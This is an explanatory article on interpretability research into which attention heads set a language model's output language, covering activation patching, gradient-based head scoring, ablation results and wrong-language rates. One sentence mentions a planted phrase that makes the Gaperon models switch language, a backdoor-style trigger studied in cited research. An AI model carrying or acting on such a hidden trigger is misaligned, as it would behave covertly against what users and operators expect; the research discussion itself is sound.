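# Steering attention heads to make a language model answer in a chosen language, and what it does to accuracy

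## Output language, attention heads and code-switching

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most current models learned from text in many languages and can write in many of them, but they sometimes answer in the wrong language even when the content is fine. One way to correct this is to change the output of a few of the model's internal parts, called attention heads, while it runs, without retraining the model.

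*Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical failure. When asked in Thai to summarise a Thai BBC news article, Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, wrote a fluent one-line summary in English. Across 100 articles per language, the model summarised 78% of the Thai articles in Thai, 67% of the Spanish ones in Spanish, and only 35% of the Vietnamese ones in Vietnamese.

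An operator (whoever deploys the model, such as a Thai news service) has good reasons to want answers in a fixed language. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) point out that readers may not understand an answer in the wrong language, and that such answers are more common in languages with little training text, whose speakers already get the worst service. Answers in the wrong language also make evaluations less reliable. Liu and colleagues left Mistral-7B out of one of their experiments because its summaries would have scored low just for being in English.

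### What a single head adds

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. In the form that Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, use, with the letters changed slightly,

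$$x_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + A_t^{l} + F_t^{l}$$

where $x_t^l$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, $A_t^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $F_t^l$ is what the feed-forward block adds. The running total $x_t$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. So a model "writes Thai" when Thai tokens keep coming out ahead of English ones, and anything that shifts the stream can in principle shift the language.

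Each head computes three vectors per token from the stream: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q_j$, $K_j$ and $V_j$ for head number $j$, they give

$$\text{head}_j = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_j K_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V_j$$

The product $Q_j K_j^T$ measures how well the current token's query matches the key of each token it can attend to. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

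The usual formula for the whole set of $n$ heads joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. That looks as if $W_O$ blends the heads beyond recovery, but it doesn't. Cut $W_O$ into $n$ horizontal blocks, one for each head, and the product becomes a plain sum:

$$\text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_n)\,W_O = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{head}_j\, W_O^{(j)}$$

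Every head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream. If two heads contribute (2, 0) and (1, 3), the layer's attention adds (3, 3). Silencing the second head leaves the first head's contribution of (2, 0) unchanged. Liu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a number $g_j$ so that they can adjust heads individually. Zero switches the head off (ablation), a value between zero and one weakens it, and a value above one strengthens it. In newer models such as Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and values to save memory, but each head keeps its own queries, so the attention output is still a sum of one vector per head.

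This independence holds only within the layer. Every later layer takes the altered stream as input, so its heads and feed-forward blocks also compute something different. The effect of changing one head on the final answer includes all of these later changes.

A model of 8 to 12 billion parameters has about a thousand attention heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) swapped head outputs between runs and found that only 5 to 10 heads, under 1% of the total, had a markedly larger effect on translation than the rest. Activation steering adds a fixed steering vector, scaled by the steering strength α, to the activations while the model runs. To steer through heads, Lasnier and colleagues average a head's output over many example prompts, multiply the average by the output matrix, and add the result to the residual stream at that head's layer.

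### Where in the stack the output language takes shape

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) summarises a rough pattern reported in the literature. The input language is most distinct in the early layers and the output language in the late layers, while the middle layers hold representations that are more language-neutral and closer to meaning.

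Nie and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, and used a tool that translates the stream at any layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. For all four languages, English tokens dominated the top ten candidates through the early and middle layers, whether or not the model went on to answer in the expected language. The expected language overtook English in the last few layers when the model answered in that language, but not when it was about to slip into a wrong one.

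Reading out candidates shows what is present at a layer, but not what that layer causes. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested causes by activation patching. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and looked at what changed. As a control, they also copied from a good run on an unrelated sentence.

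In Gemma 3 4B, patches (internal states copied from another run) did almost nothing before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, patches from runs that translated into English switched the output to English, and it made no measurable difference whether they came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. So the state at that depth carried "write English" and nothing about the particular sentence. Content first appeared at layer 17. On a four-choice reading-comprehension test, accuracy with the matching patch rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated patch stayed near chance. Switches to other languages mostly appeared only at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. Across the three models, the English signal appeared 41 to 56% of the way through the layers, content 44 to 59%, and the specific non-English language 71 to 88%.

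The evidence is weakest for the last stage. In the two larger models, the evidence for its location comes from pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk against Swedish and Ukrainian against Russian. In Gemma, a patch switched the language of at most 12% of outputs for such pairs, while the figure for more distant pairs, such as Khmer against Chinese, was 44%. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one token position at a time, so they could have missed a language signal spread over several positions.

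Researchers disagree about what the English in a model's middle layers means. Some think the model in effect translates its input into English, reasons in English, and translates back. Others think it works with shared concepts, which lie close to English because most of the training text was English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and a shared multilingual space still formed. This favours the second view, at least for small models, and the tilt towards English probably comes from the mix of training data.

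The pattern is also less clear than "neutral in the middle" suggests. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) fed parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French to Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the vectors of each sentence. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest their own language's average. If the middle layers were neutral, a Spanish sentence would be no closer to the Spanish average than to the French one. This needn't contradict the patching results, because Martins and Dunn measured whether the language of the *input* remains recoverable. A model could carry that information through every layer but use it to decide what to write only in the late ones. Finding language information in a layer or head is therefore poor evidence that the layer or head sets the output language.

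### Three kinds of mixing

People who speak two languages often mix them, which linguists call code-switching. With language models the word can refer to three quite different things.

The first is code-switched input, a prompt that mixes languages. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, a benchmark of Korean–English prompts, give the example "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The sentence structure is English, and human annotators expected the answer in English. Other mixed prompts put the instruction in one language and the material in another, and the expected language then depends on the task. A Korean question about an English passage calls for a Korean answer, whereas a Korean request to edit an English draft calls for English. Users stated the language they wanted for the answer in only about 13%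 of the 335 real Korean–English conversations that Oh and colleagues examined.

A user may also want a mixed answer. For example, someone who asks in Korean about a training programme may want a Korean explanation that keeps the English names of the exercises. Translating every name would make the answer worse. Oh and colleagues therefore do not count names and technical terms kept from the prompt as errors.

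Unwanted switching is one form of wrong-language output. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 23 languages as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using software tools. Agents that should have been writing in another language often put an English line such as "Let me check the weather now" before a tool call. More oddly, Oh and colleagues found stray Japanese or Russian in answers that should have been entirely in Korean.

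In both of the last two cases, a program that labels the language of a text detects two languages in one answer. The cases differ only in whether the user wanted the mixing, so an intervention that raises language accuracy to 100% may have removed mixing that the user asked for.

### How often the language is wrong

For ordinary chat, answering in the language of the prompt is close to solved, even in small models from 2024. Answering in a different language on request is much harder, especially when the prompt is not in English. Sterz and colleagues measured both, using the Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB) and MultiQ, a set of simple questions in many languages. The figures are the percentage of lines in the right language without steering.

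| Model | Prompt's language (LCB) | Prompt's language (MultiQ) | Another language, English prompt (LCB) | Another language, non-English prompt (MultiQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.3 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 81.8 | 35.7 |

Llama 3.1 wrote German on request in 95.2% of lines when the prompt was in English, but in 36.7% when it was not, so the harder languages in the last column, such as Basque and Swahili, don't explain the drop. A pull towards English doesn't explain it either. When a non-English prompt asked for English, Llama 3.1 mostly stayed in the language of the prompt and wrote English in 11.9% of lines.

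Much worse figures for the first test are still cited, but they are mostly out of date. Nie and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B, tuned mainly on English, kept every line in the prompt's language in only 36.5% of its answers, while a version with multilingual tuning did so in 96.8%.

Larger models sometimes switch out of the user's language during longer tasks. Kuang and colleagues tested five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in environments where the instructions and tool descriptions were also in the user's language. Depending on the model, 89.0 to 98.8% of runs stayed entirely in the right language for high-resource languages (a group that includes English), and 81.7 to 89.6% did for low-resource ones such as Khmer and Tamil. Results also varied by type of task, from 99.9% for one model on everyday services like food delivery to 57.5% for another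 on long planning problems. The measure is strict because a single passage in the wrong language fails the whole run. Of 20 failed planning runs that Kuang and colleagues read, 13 had an English sentence introducing the plan, which is a less serious problem than an unreadable plan. Of the switches they labelled, 91.2% were into English.

Code-switched prompts can push models away from English. Oh and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1. The models answered in the expected language 60.9 to 85.8% of the time when prompts mixed languages within a sentence, and 57.9 to 68.0% of the time when the instruction and the material were in different languages. Most errors came when the answer should have been in English. When English questions contained Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. The models seem to choose a language from surface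 cues, such as the share of each script in the prompt and the language of its last word. When the prompt named the answer language, all five used it almost every time.

So these models can write in the expected language but often answer in a different one. The content of their answers may not suffer. In the *LinguaMap* (2026) experiments, Qwen-3-32B kept its task accuracy high while its language accuracy fell sharply, especially on code-switched prompts. For such a model, a small change that affects only the choice of language could be enough.

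## How the heads that set the output language are found

To change only the choice of language, an operator first has to know which of a model's thousand or so heads to change. Researchers have searched for these heads in two main ways. Activation patching copies a head's output from one run of the model into another and measures whether the model moves towards the target language. The other method removes heads, or estimates the effect of removing them, to find which removals make the model worse at handling a language. The two methods identify different parts of the model, and only activation patching directly tests whether a head affects the choice of language.

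### Activation patching on translation prompts

Lasnier and colleagues searched for these heads with translation prompts, which can vary the target language while keeping almost everything else fixed. Their clean prompt contains five example sentences with translations, followed by a sixth sentence for the model to translate. It has no instruction and names no language, so in an English-to-French prompt, only the five French translations show that the answer should be in French.

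The corrupted prompt contains the same English sentences, but each example translation is in some other language, such as Japanese, Hindi or Arabic. The translations are still correct, so the prompt shows the model what the task is but no longer which language to write in.

Lasnier and colleagues then run the model on the corrupted prompt and replace the output of one head with that head's average output over clean prompts. If the correct French answer becomes more likely, the head carries something about the target language. They measure the change as

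$$\Delta_h = \log p\left(y \mid \tilde{c},\ a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h\right) - \log p\left(y \mid \tilde{c}\right)$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the corrupted prompt, $y$ is the correct next token, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the corrupted run, and $\bar{a}_h$ is its average over clean prompts. If the patch raises the probability of the right French token from 2% to 20%, $\Delta_h$ is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If the patch changes nothing, $\Delta_h$ is zero. Repeating this for every head gives one number per head.

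A head's output on a single clean prompt could also carry traces of the sentences in that prompt. Averaging over many clean prompts mostly leaves what they have in common, and they differ from the corrupted prompts in that all their example answers are in French. The sentences came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in over 200 languages. Lasnier and colleagues divided 997 of them into groups of six, which gives 166 prompts for each translation direction.

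A translation has many tokens, however, and $\Delta_h$ applies to only one of them. The choice could matter a lot, because once an answer is under way it gives its own language away. After "Peu après le début des", a model will probably continue in French whatever the examples looked like. So Lasnier and colleagues feed the model the correct translation token by token under both prompts, and look for the position where the two sets of predictions differ most:

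$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ D_{KL}\left(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\right)$$

Here $c$ is the clean prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the correct translation before position $i$. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, compares two probability distributions over the next token $v$. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and large when a token is likely under the clean prompt but unlikely under the corrupted one. The researchers then patch at position $i^*$.

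Using the KL method to choose the patching position turned out to be mostly unnecessary for finding the heads. For English-to-French translation in Gemma 3 4B, patching at the first token of the answer gave the same top two language heads as the KL method: head 0 in layer 24 and head 7 in layer 17. This is expected because the first token usually determines the language unless it is a name or a punctuation mark. Even a randomly chosen position gave similar top heads. The choice of position mattered more for steering in the smaller Gemma models, where the KL method at least removes the need to tune it by hand.

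### How few heads stand out, and how stable they are

Lasnier and colleagues ran the full search on Gemma 3 12B in 20 translation directions: English into and out of Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. The 5 to 10 heads that scored clearly higher than the rest were largely the same in every direction, so an operator doesn't need a separate search for each language. The search found nearly the same heads with one example translation in the prompt as with five. With no examples, every head's $\Delta_h$ was low because the prompt contained nothing to corrupt.

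The patches had smaller effects when the target language was English, probably because the model defaults to English anyway and a head adds little. Effects were also smaller for Wolof, which has little training text, but they came from mostly the same heads. In the Qwen3 models, a single head stood out for French, Chinese and Arabic, but almost none did for Swahili, which these models write poorly. So the search depends on the model already being able to write the language.

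The evidence is also thinner outside Gemma 3 12B. Lasnier and colleagues tested five translation directions on most of the other models and only two, English to French and back, on Gemma 3 27B. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, more heads were involved, and some patches made the right token less likely. All the models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants.

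The search finds different heads when the prompts are corrupted differently. Lasnier and colleagues also made prompts in which the example answers stayed in French but were unrelated to the English sentences. Patching then identified the translation heads, which preserve the meaning of the sentence and are mostly separate from the heads that set the output language. This shows that a large $\Delta_h$ doesn't just mark heads that matter for everything.

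### Patching outside translation

Translation-pair prompts are unusual, and the heads found with them may matter only for those prompts. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text to run a similar search on Gaperon, a family of English–French models. They took 1,000 English web passages, split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For German, the clean run used the German opening and the corrupted run used the English one, both followed by the same German continuation. They patched each head's average clean output into the corrupted run and measured the probability of the continuation's first token.

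Again, at most 10 heads stood out. The clearest ones for French in the 8B model were in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues compared the top ten heads for different languages using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads that two lists share by the number that appear in either. In the 8B model the index ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, so two lists shared 5 to 8 of their ten heads. The expected value for random lists is below 0.01.

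This version of the test isolates heads that set the output language less well than the translation version does. The clean and corrupted openings are in different languages, so a head that only detects the language of the *input* could also score well. In the translation prompts, the sentence to translate is the same in both runs, and only the example answers change.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered questions about coloured shapes in several languages. Copying the outputs of 16 language heads from a run in another language made the 8B model switch to that language, while still giving the right content for its own image, in 95.3% of cases. The 4B model did so in 93.0% of cases and the 2B model in only 23.7%. In 55.7% of cases, the 2B model gave the exact word from the other run, so its language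 heads apparently carry the answer as well as the language. A search in a small model may therefore find heads that change the language only because they change the whole answer, so it is worth checking whether the answer still matches the model's own image after the outputs are copied.

### Earlier searches with single words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used single words to look for important heads. To get Llama 2 7B to write a Chinese word next, they gave it the English word, such as "cloud", followed by the Chinese name of the Chinese language. In the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the language name with "Nothing". They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while holding the remaining components at their normal values. They patched in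 the opposite direction from Lasnier and colleagues, putting output from the counterfactual prompt into the original run to measure how much worse the model's prediction became.

Fewer than 5% of heads changed the score of the correct word by more than 1%. These heads clustered in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers, and translation directions with the same source or target language shared over 60% of them. Switching these heads off one after another sharply reduced accuracy on English-to-Chinese words, while switching off random heads changed accuracy by less than 2%.

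Replacing the language name with "Nothing" removes both the target language and the cue to translate, so this single-word search should find a mixture of language heads and translation heads. Lasnier and colleagues found this mixture when they applied their own method to Llama 2 7B. Four of the search's top five heads were language heads, and its eighth-ranked head was one of the strongest translation heads they found.

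The most important head in the earlier search, head 8 in the final layer, didn't appear in either group. Its $\Delta_h$ was close to zero, possibly because of the averaging. A head that writes the particular word, "cloud" in one prompt and "snow" in the next, matters a great deal to each answer, but its average output over many prompts contains no useful word.

Another disagreement probably comes from which tokens are scored. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for translation heads in Llama 2 7B by measuring the probability of whole translated sentences. Three of their top five heads are also among the top five translation heads of Lasnier and colleagues. Since most tokens in a sentence come after its language is settled, a score over the whole sentence mainly measures how much a head helps with content.

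Lasnier and colleagues searched for heads in base models, but most operators would want to steer a chat model. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on translation data barely changed the set of heads that mattered, while continuing its original training on a billion more tokens of general text changed the set considerably. Heads found in a base model may therefore also work in a lightly tuned version of it, though fine-tuning on translation is a much narrower change than turning a model into a chat assistant.

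### LAHIS: estimating what a language loses without a head

Liu and colleagues started from a different question: which heads does a model need in order to handle text in a given language? The obvious experiment is to switch off a head and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting, say, Chinese text. The importance of head $h$ for language $c$ is then

$$I_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\mathcal{L}(h = 0 \mid x) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right]$$

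where $\mathcal{X}_c$ is a collection of texts in that language and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, has 1,024 heads, so doing this exactly would take 1,024 extra passes over the texts for each language.

Their method, LAHIS (Language Attention Head Importance Scores), estimates all the values together. It starts from the number that multiplies each head's output, here written $m_h$. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the slope of the loss at $m_h = 1$, the unchanged model, to guess what would happen at $m_h = 0$, with the head switched off:

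$$\mathcal{L}(m_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(m_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_h}$$

A single backward pass, the calculation normally used during training to work out how to adjust a model's weights, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each head's strength. A negative slope means that turning the head down raises the loss, so the head is helping, while a positive slope means the head is making the predictions worse.

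The size of the slope alone would rank a harmful head as highly as a helpful one. Liu and colleagues therefore count a head's effect only on texts where the slope is negative:

$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_h \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{I}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose a head has slopes of −0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2 on four texts. Its average effect size is 0.2, and its LAHIS score is (0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.1. But the estimated net effect of removing it is zero, because the gains on two texts cancel the losses on the other two. The score is therefore somewhat too high for heads with large but mixed effects. It is also based on the loss changing linearly as the head's multiplier goes from one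 to zero, which may not happen if other heads compensate for the missing one. For both reasons, switching the chosen heads off and measuring the result gives better evidence than the scores.

Liu and colleagues computed the scores on Wikipedia text, with several hundred thousand tokens per language. They took the top 2% of heads for each language, left out those that mattered for every language, and treated the remainder as language-specific heads. Then they switched these heads off and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones. A selection of the results shows how much the effect varied:

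| Model | Language | Unchanged | Random heads off | Language-specific heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |

In every language and all three models, switching off the language-specific heads did more damage than switching off the same number of random heads. The proportional damage was smallest for English in each model, perhaps because so many other heads also handle English. Liu and colleagues also measured how switching off each language's heads affected the other languages. For almost every language, switching off its own heads did the most damage.

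### Heads that every language needs

Some heads scored highly for every language, and Liu and colleagues call these language-general heads. To find them, they took the top 4% of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19% in Llama, and kept the ones that appeared in every list. These made up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. Because the cut-offs differ so much, the two percentages are weak evidence of which model has more such heads.

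Switching off the language-general heads made summaries of BBC articles worse. Liu and colleagues scored the summaries with BERTScore, which measures how similar a text's words are, in context, to those of a reference text. Averaged over seven languages, the score fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Switching off random heads instead left it at 77.7 in Aya and 66.8 in Llama. Some summaries became repetitive or meaningless. The size of the drop varied by language. In Aya, the score fell from 68.3 to 47.9 for Indonesian, but only from 85.7 to 84.0 for Hindi.

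Some attention heads can score at the top of the list for Thai without being specific to Thai. An operator should leave these heads alone, because weakening them to suppress Thai would also damage the model's output in other languages.

### A search by pruning

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off heads in Aya-23-8B one at a time, which Liu and colleagues had avoided doing. Naufil wanted to find heads that could be deleted when a product needs only a few languages. The model answered 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers. Some heads affected accuracy only in English, some only in Hindi, some in both and some in neither.

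These categories rest on weak evidence. Naufil tested only about the last third of the model's layers, while Liu and colleagues found the important heads in the same model mostly in the lower layers. Naufil also didn't compare the results with what chance would produce across several hundred heads. One example suggests that chance played a large part. When asked which kind of uranium compound is more dangerous, the intact model answered correctly, but switching off any one of eight heads led to the same wrong answer. It is unlikely that all eight specialise in something this question needs. More likely, the model was already close to the wrong answer, and almost any disturbance could change its answer.

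The judge scored only the content of the answers, and its instructions didn't mention language, so an English answer to a Hindi question could have counted as correct. Even with better controls, this experiment could not have found the heads that set the output language.

### Why patching and LAHIS select different heads

Liu and colleagues found their high-scoring heads mostly in the lower layers, whereas most of the heads found by patching were in the middle and late layers. These results are compatible because the two methods hold different things constant.

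As a hypothetical example, a model that can write Thai might have two heads that matter for Thai output. One, in an early layer, helps assemble pieces of Thai words into whole words. The other, in a later layer, passes on the information that the example answers were in Thai. On Thai Wikipedia text, removing the word-assembling head makes nearly every prediction worse, so it gets a high LAHIS score. Removing the other head may have little effect, because the preceding text is all in Thai, which already makes it clear which language comes next.

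In an English-to-Thai patching test, the ranking of the two heads reverses. Patching the lower head does almost nothing, because at the start of the answer there is no Thai word to assemble yet. The upper head's output is what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, and restoring the clean output makes Thai more likely.

Evidence from whole layers fits this account. Qian and Scherrer patched the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B and found that switches to English and other high-resource languages in Latin script appeared at layers 15 to 17. Switches between closely related languages appeared only at layer 24, and switches to other languages appeared in between. The top two language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for English to French in that model are in layers 17 and 24. The depths roughly agree even though the methods are quite different, but two heads are too few to prove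 much.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3.5 2B, for a direction in the residual stream that separates Chinese from English. Removing this direction in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output close to its normal 0.89, but removing it at layer 24, the last layer, cut the share to 0.18.

The division between heads that choose a language and heads that help the model use it isn't exact. Liu and colleagues stopped Mistral-7B from slipping into English by switching off heads that LAHIS had ranked highly for English, so at least some of those heads affect the choice of language. Perplexity can't separate the two roles, because it rises both when a model gets worse at German and when the model is as good at German as before but gives more probability to English words.

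Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues switched off heads that patching had identified both on ordinary text and for a planted phrase that makes Gaperon change language. German perplexity rose by about 0.2 to 50 points, depending on the model and set-up. French perplexity didn't change significantly in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers think this is because Gaperon saw so much French in training that French became a default, which a head no longer has to switch on. If so, a perplexity test on French can miss a head that controls the choice of French.

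### How much a high score proves

A large $\Delta_h$ is evidence that, when the prompt leaves the language open, giving this head its usual French output makes French more likely. The search doesn't test whether the head can do more, such as override a prompt that clearly calls for another language, which is much of why language heads are of interest. It also doesn't show that the model needs the head, since several heads may carry the same signal.

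Switching heads off tests whether the model needs them, and the result depends on the language. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the top 1% of language heads in Gemma 3 12B and gave it sentences they had not used in the search, this time explicitly telling it to translate. The model still wrote English when translating into English, but when translating out of English it could no longer keep to the target language and often mixed several in one sentence. In the 8B vision-language model of *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, switching off the 16 language heads changed the output to English in 94% of German and French runs, but every Chinese run stayed in Chinese. So a model does not always need these heads to write a language, even though patching them can change which language it writes.

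Claims based on switching heads off also require care with the code and the controls. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that setting a slice of the attention block's final output to zero removes part of every head's contribution, rather than removing one head. Liu and colleagues avoid this mistake by applying their mask before the output matrix $W_O$.

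Huang also recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, on text that wasn't used to choose them. In GPT-2, a small model with 144 heads, the top five heads for a task passed this comparison easily. The evidence that they mattered specifically for that task was much weaker, and a larger rerun didn't support that claim.

This second control matters for LAHIS because Liu and colleagues compared their heads with random ones but don't report matching them by layer. LAHIS selects mostly lower-layer heads, and every later layer builds on the lower ones, so some of the extra damage from removing them could come from depth alone. But depth can't explain why Thai is harmed most by removing the Thai heads and Greek by removing the Greek ones, so there is still good evidence for language-specific heads. The exact gaps between chosen and random heads are less reliable.

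Patching is the better place to start for an operator who wants to set the output language, because it scores heads by their effect on which language the model answers in. It is still unclear how much the resulting list would differ from a LAHIS list. Lasnier and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both studied Llama 3.2 3B, but neither group compared its heads with the other's. A simple experiment would be to compare the two lists on that model and then steer with each in turn.

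## What these heads carry, and what they leave to other parts of the model

Steering language heads can leave an answer's content intact only if those heads carry little besides the language. If a head that pushes the model towards French also helps it recall a fact, steering that head will make some answers wrong. The evidence that these heads carry language separately from content is good for short outputs from models of about 4 billion parameters and up, but weaker for very small models and for long chains of reasoning.

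### Language and meaning in translation

Lasnier and colleagues searched separately for language heads and translation heads. For the top 5% of each kind in Gemma 3 12B, the Jaccard index (heads on both lists divided by heads on either) is 0.13, so two lists of 50 heads would share 11 or 12. In the other models the index is typically below 0.2, so at most about a third of each list is shared. Two random 5% lists would have an index of about 0.03, so the overlap is small but well above chance. Changing the top 5% of language heads therefore also changes some heads that help preserve meaning.

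The two kinds of head also differ in their outputs. Lasnier and colleagues took the strongest head of each kind in Gemma 3 12B, averaged its output for each of the 20 translation directions, and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For the translation head, the similarity between directions was mostly 0.7 to 0.9, so its output is much the same whether the model is translating English into Hindi or French into English. For the language head, similarity was high when two directions had the same target language and otherwise mostly fell to the level of a baseline made from ordinary web text. The exceptions were pairs such as Portuguese and Spanish or Japanese and Chinese, which are related or share much of their script.

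Another way to interpret a head's average output vector is to feed it directly into the model's output step and see which tokens become more likely. In Gemma 3 4B, the language head's vector for French gives "French", "à", "pour" and "Québec". The translation head's vector gives a jumble of fragments from many scripts, which is much the same for most target languages.

The language vectors also carry associations with places and culture. The one for Swahili gives mostly English words for places and people, such as "Tanzania", "Kenyan" and "Malawi", and the one for Portuguese includes "soccer" and "Recife". Steering strongly towards Swahili might also pull an answer towards East African topics. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the words come from a single head per model, with its output read directly and later layers ignored. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, both kinds of head gave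 almost the same list of unrelated tokens.

Lasnier and colleagues tested this more directly by steering Gemma 3 12B with language vectors from one translation direction and translation-head vectors from another. The model translated into the language set by the language vectors, and translation quality stayed about the same whichever direction the translation-head vectors came from. Wolof was the main exception, probably because the model writes it poorly. So the signal to preserve a sentence's meaning is largely reusable across languages.

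### Steering or removing one kind of head

Lasnier and colleagues gave the model an English sentence with no instruction and no mention of French. When they steered only the translation heads, the model sometimes translated the sentence well, but into Chinese or Spanish. When they steered only the language heads towards French, it sometimes answered "Vrai" ("true"), as if the sentence were a true-or-false question.

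The five sentences shown were hand-picked as failures, but steering the language heads alone still gave a proper French translation of three, so the separation between language and task is incomplete. Steering towards French after an English sentence may be enough to signal that a translation is wanted. In ordinary use, the user's request already sets the task, so a missing task signal should matter less than it did here.

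Without its top 1% of language heads, Gemma 3 12B could no longer reliably write in languages other than English. In one sample output, a translation began in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono", and finished by copying the English source. In another, instead of translating a sentence about science, the model wrote a general description of the scientific method in English.

With the translation heads removed instead, the model still wrote in French but conveyed less of the content. For example, it reduced a two-sentence passage about the scientific method to one sentence saying that science aims to understand the world around us. Some outputs repeated the source. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage in both cases.

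The pattern reverses for translation into English. Removing translation heads reduced quality sharply, while removing language heads reduced it more gradually. The output stayed in English either way, as expected if English is the model's default.

The gradual drop is evidence against a clean separation. If language heads carried only the choice of language, removing them should do little harm to a translation that stays in English. Some of the loss probably comes from heads on both lists. Setting a head to zero also gives later layers an input they rarely receive, which can do damage whatever the head normally carries.

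### From picture to concept to word

Translation isn't an ideal test, because the source sentence already contains the content in words. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* takes the content from an image instead. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was given images of coloured shapes and answered questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese.

The search identified 32 "gaze heads", which read the part of the image that the question is about. Copying these heads' outputs from a run with a different image and a different language made the model name the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases, but never changed the language of its answer. Copying the outputs of the 16 language heads nearly always changed the language and never brought over the other image's shape. Copying the outputs of random heads had almost no effect on either the shape or the language.

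The gaze heads apparently output something close to a concept. Their combined output had a cosine similarity of 0.95 when the image was the same and the question was in two different languages, compared with 0.50 when the language was the same and the images were different. The output always most resembled the English or Chinese name of the shape, even when the question was in German or French.

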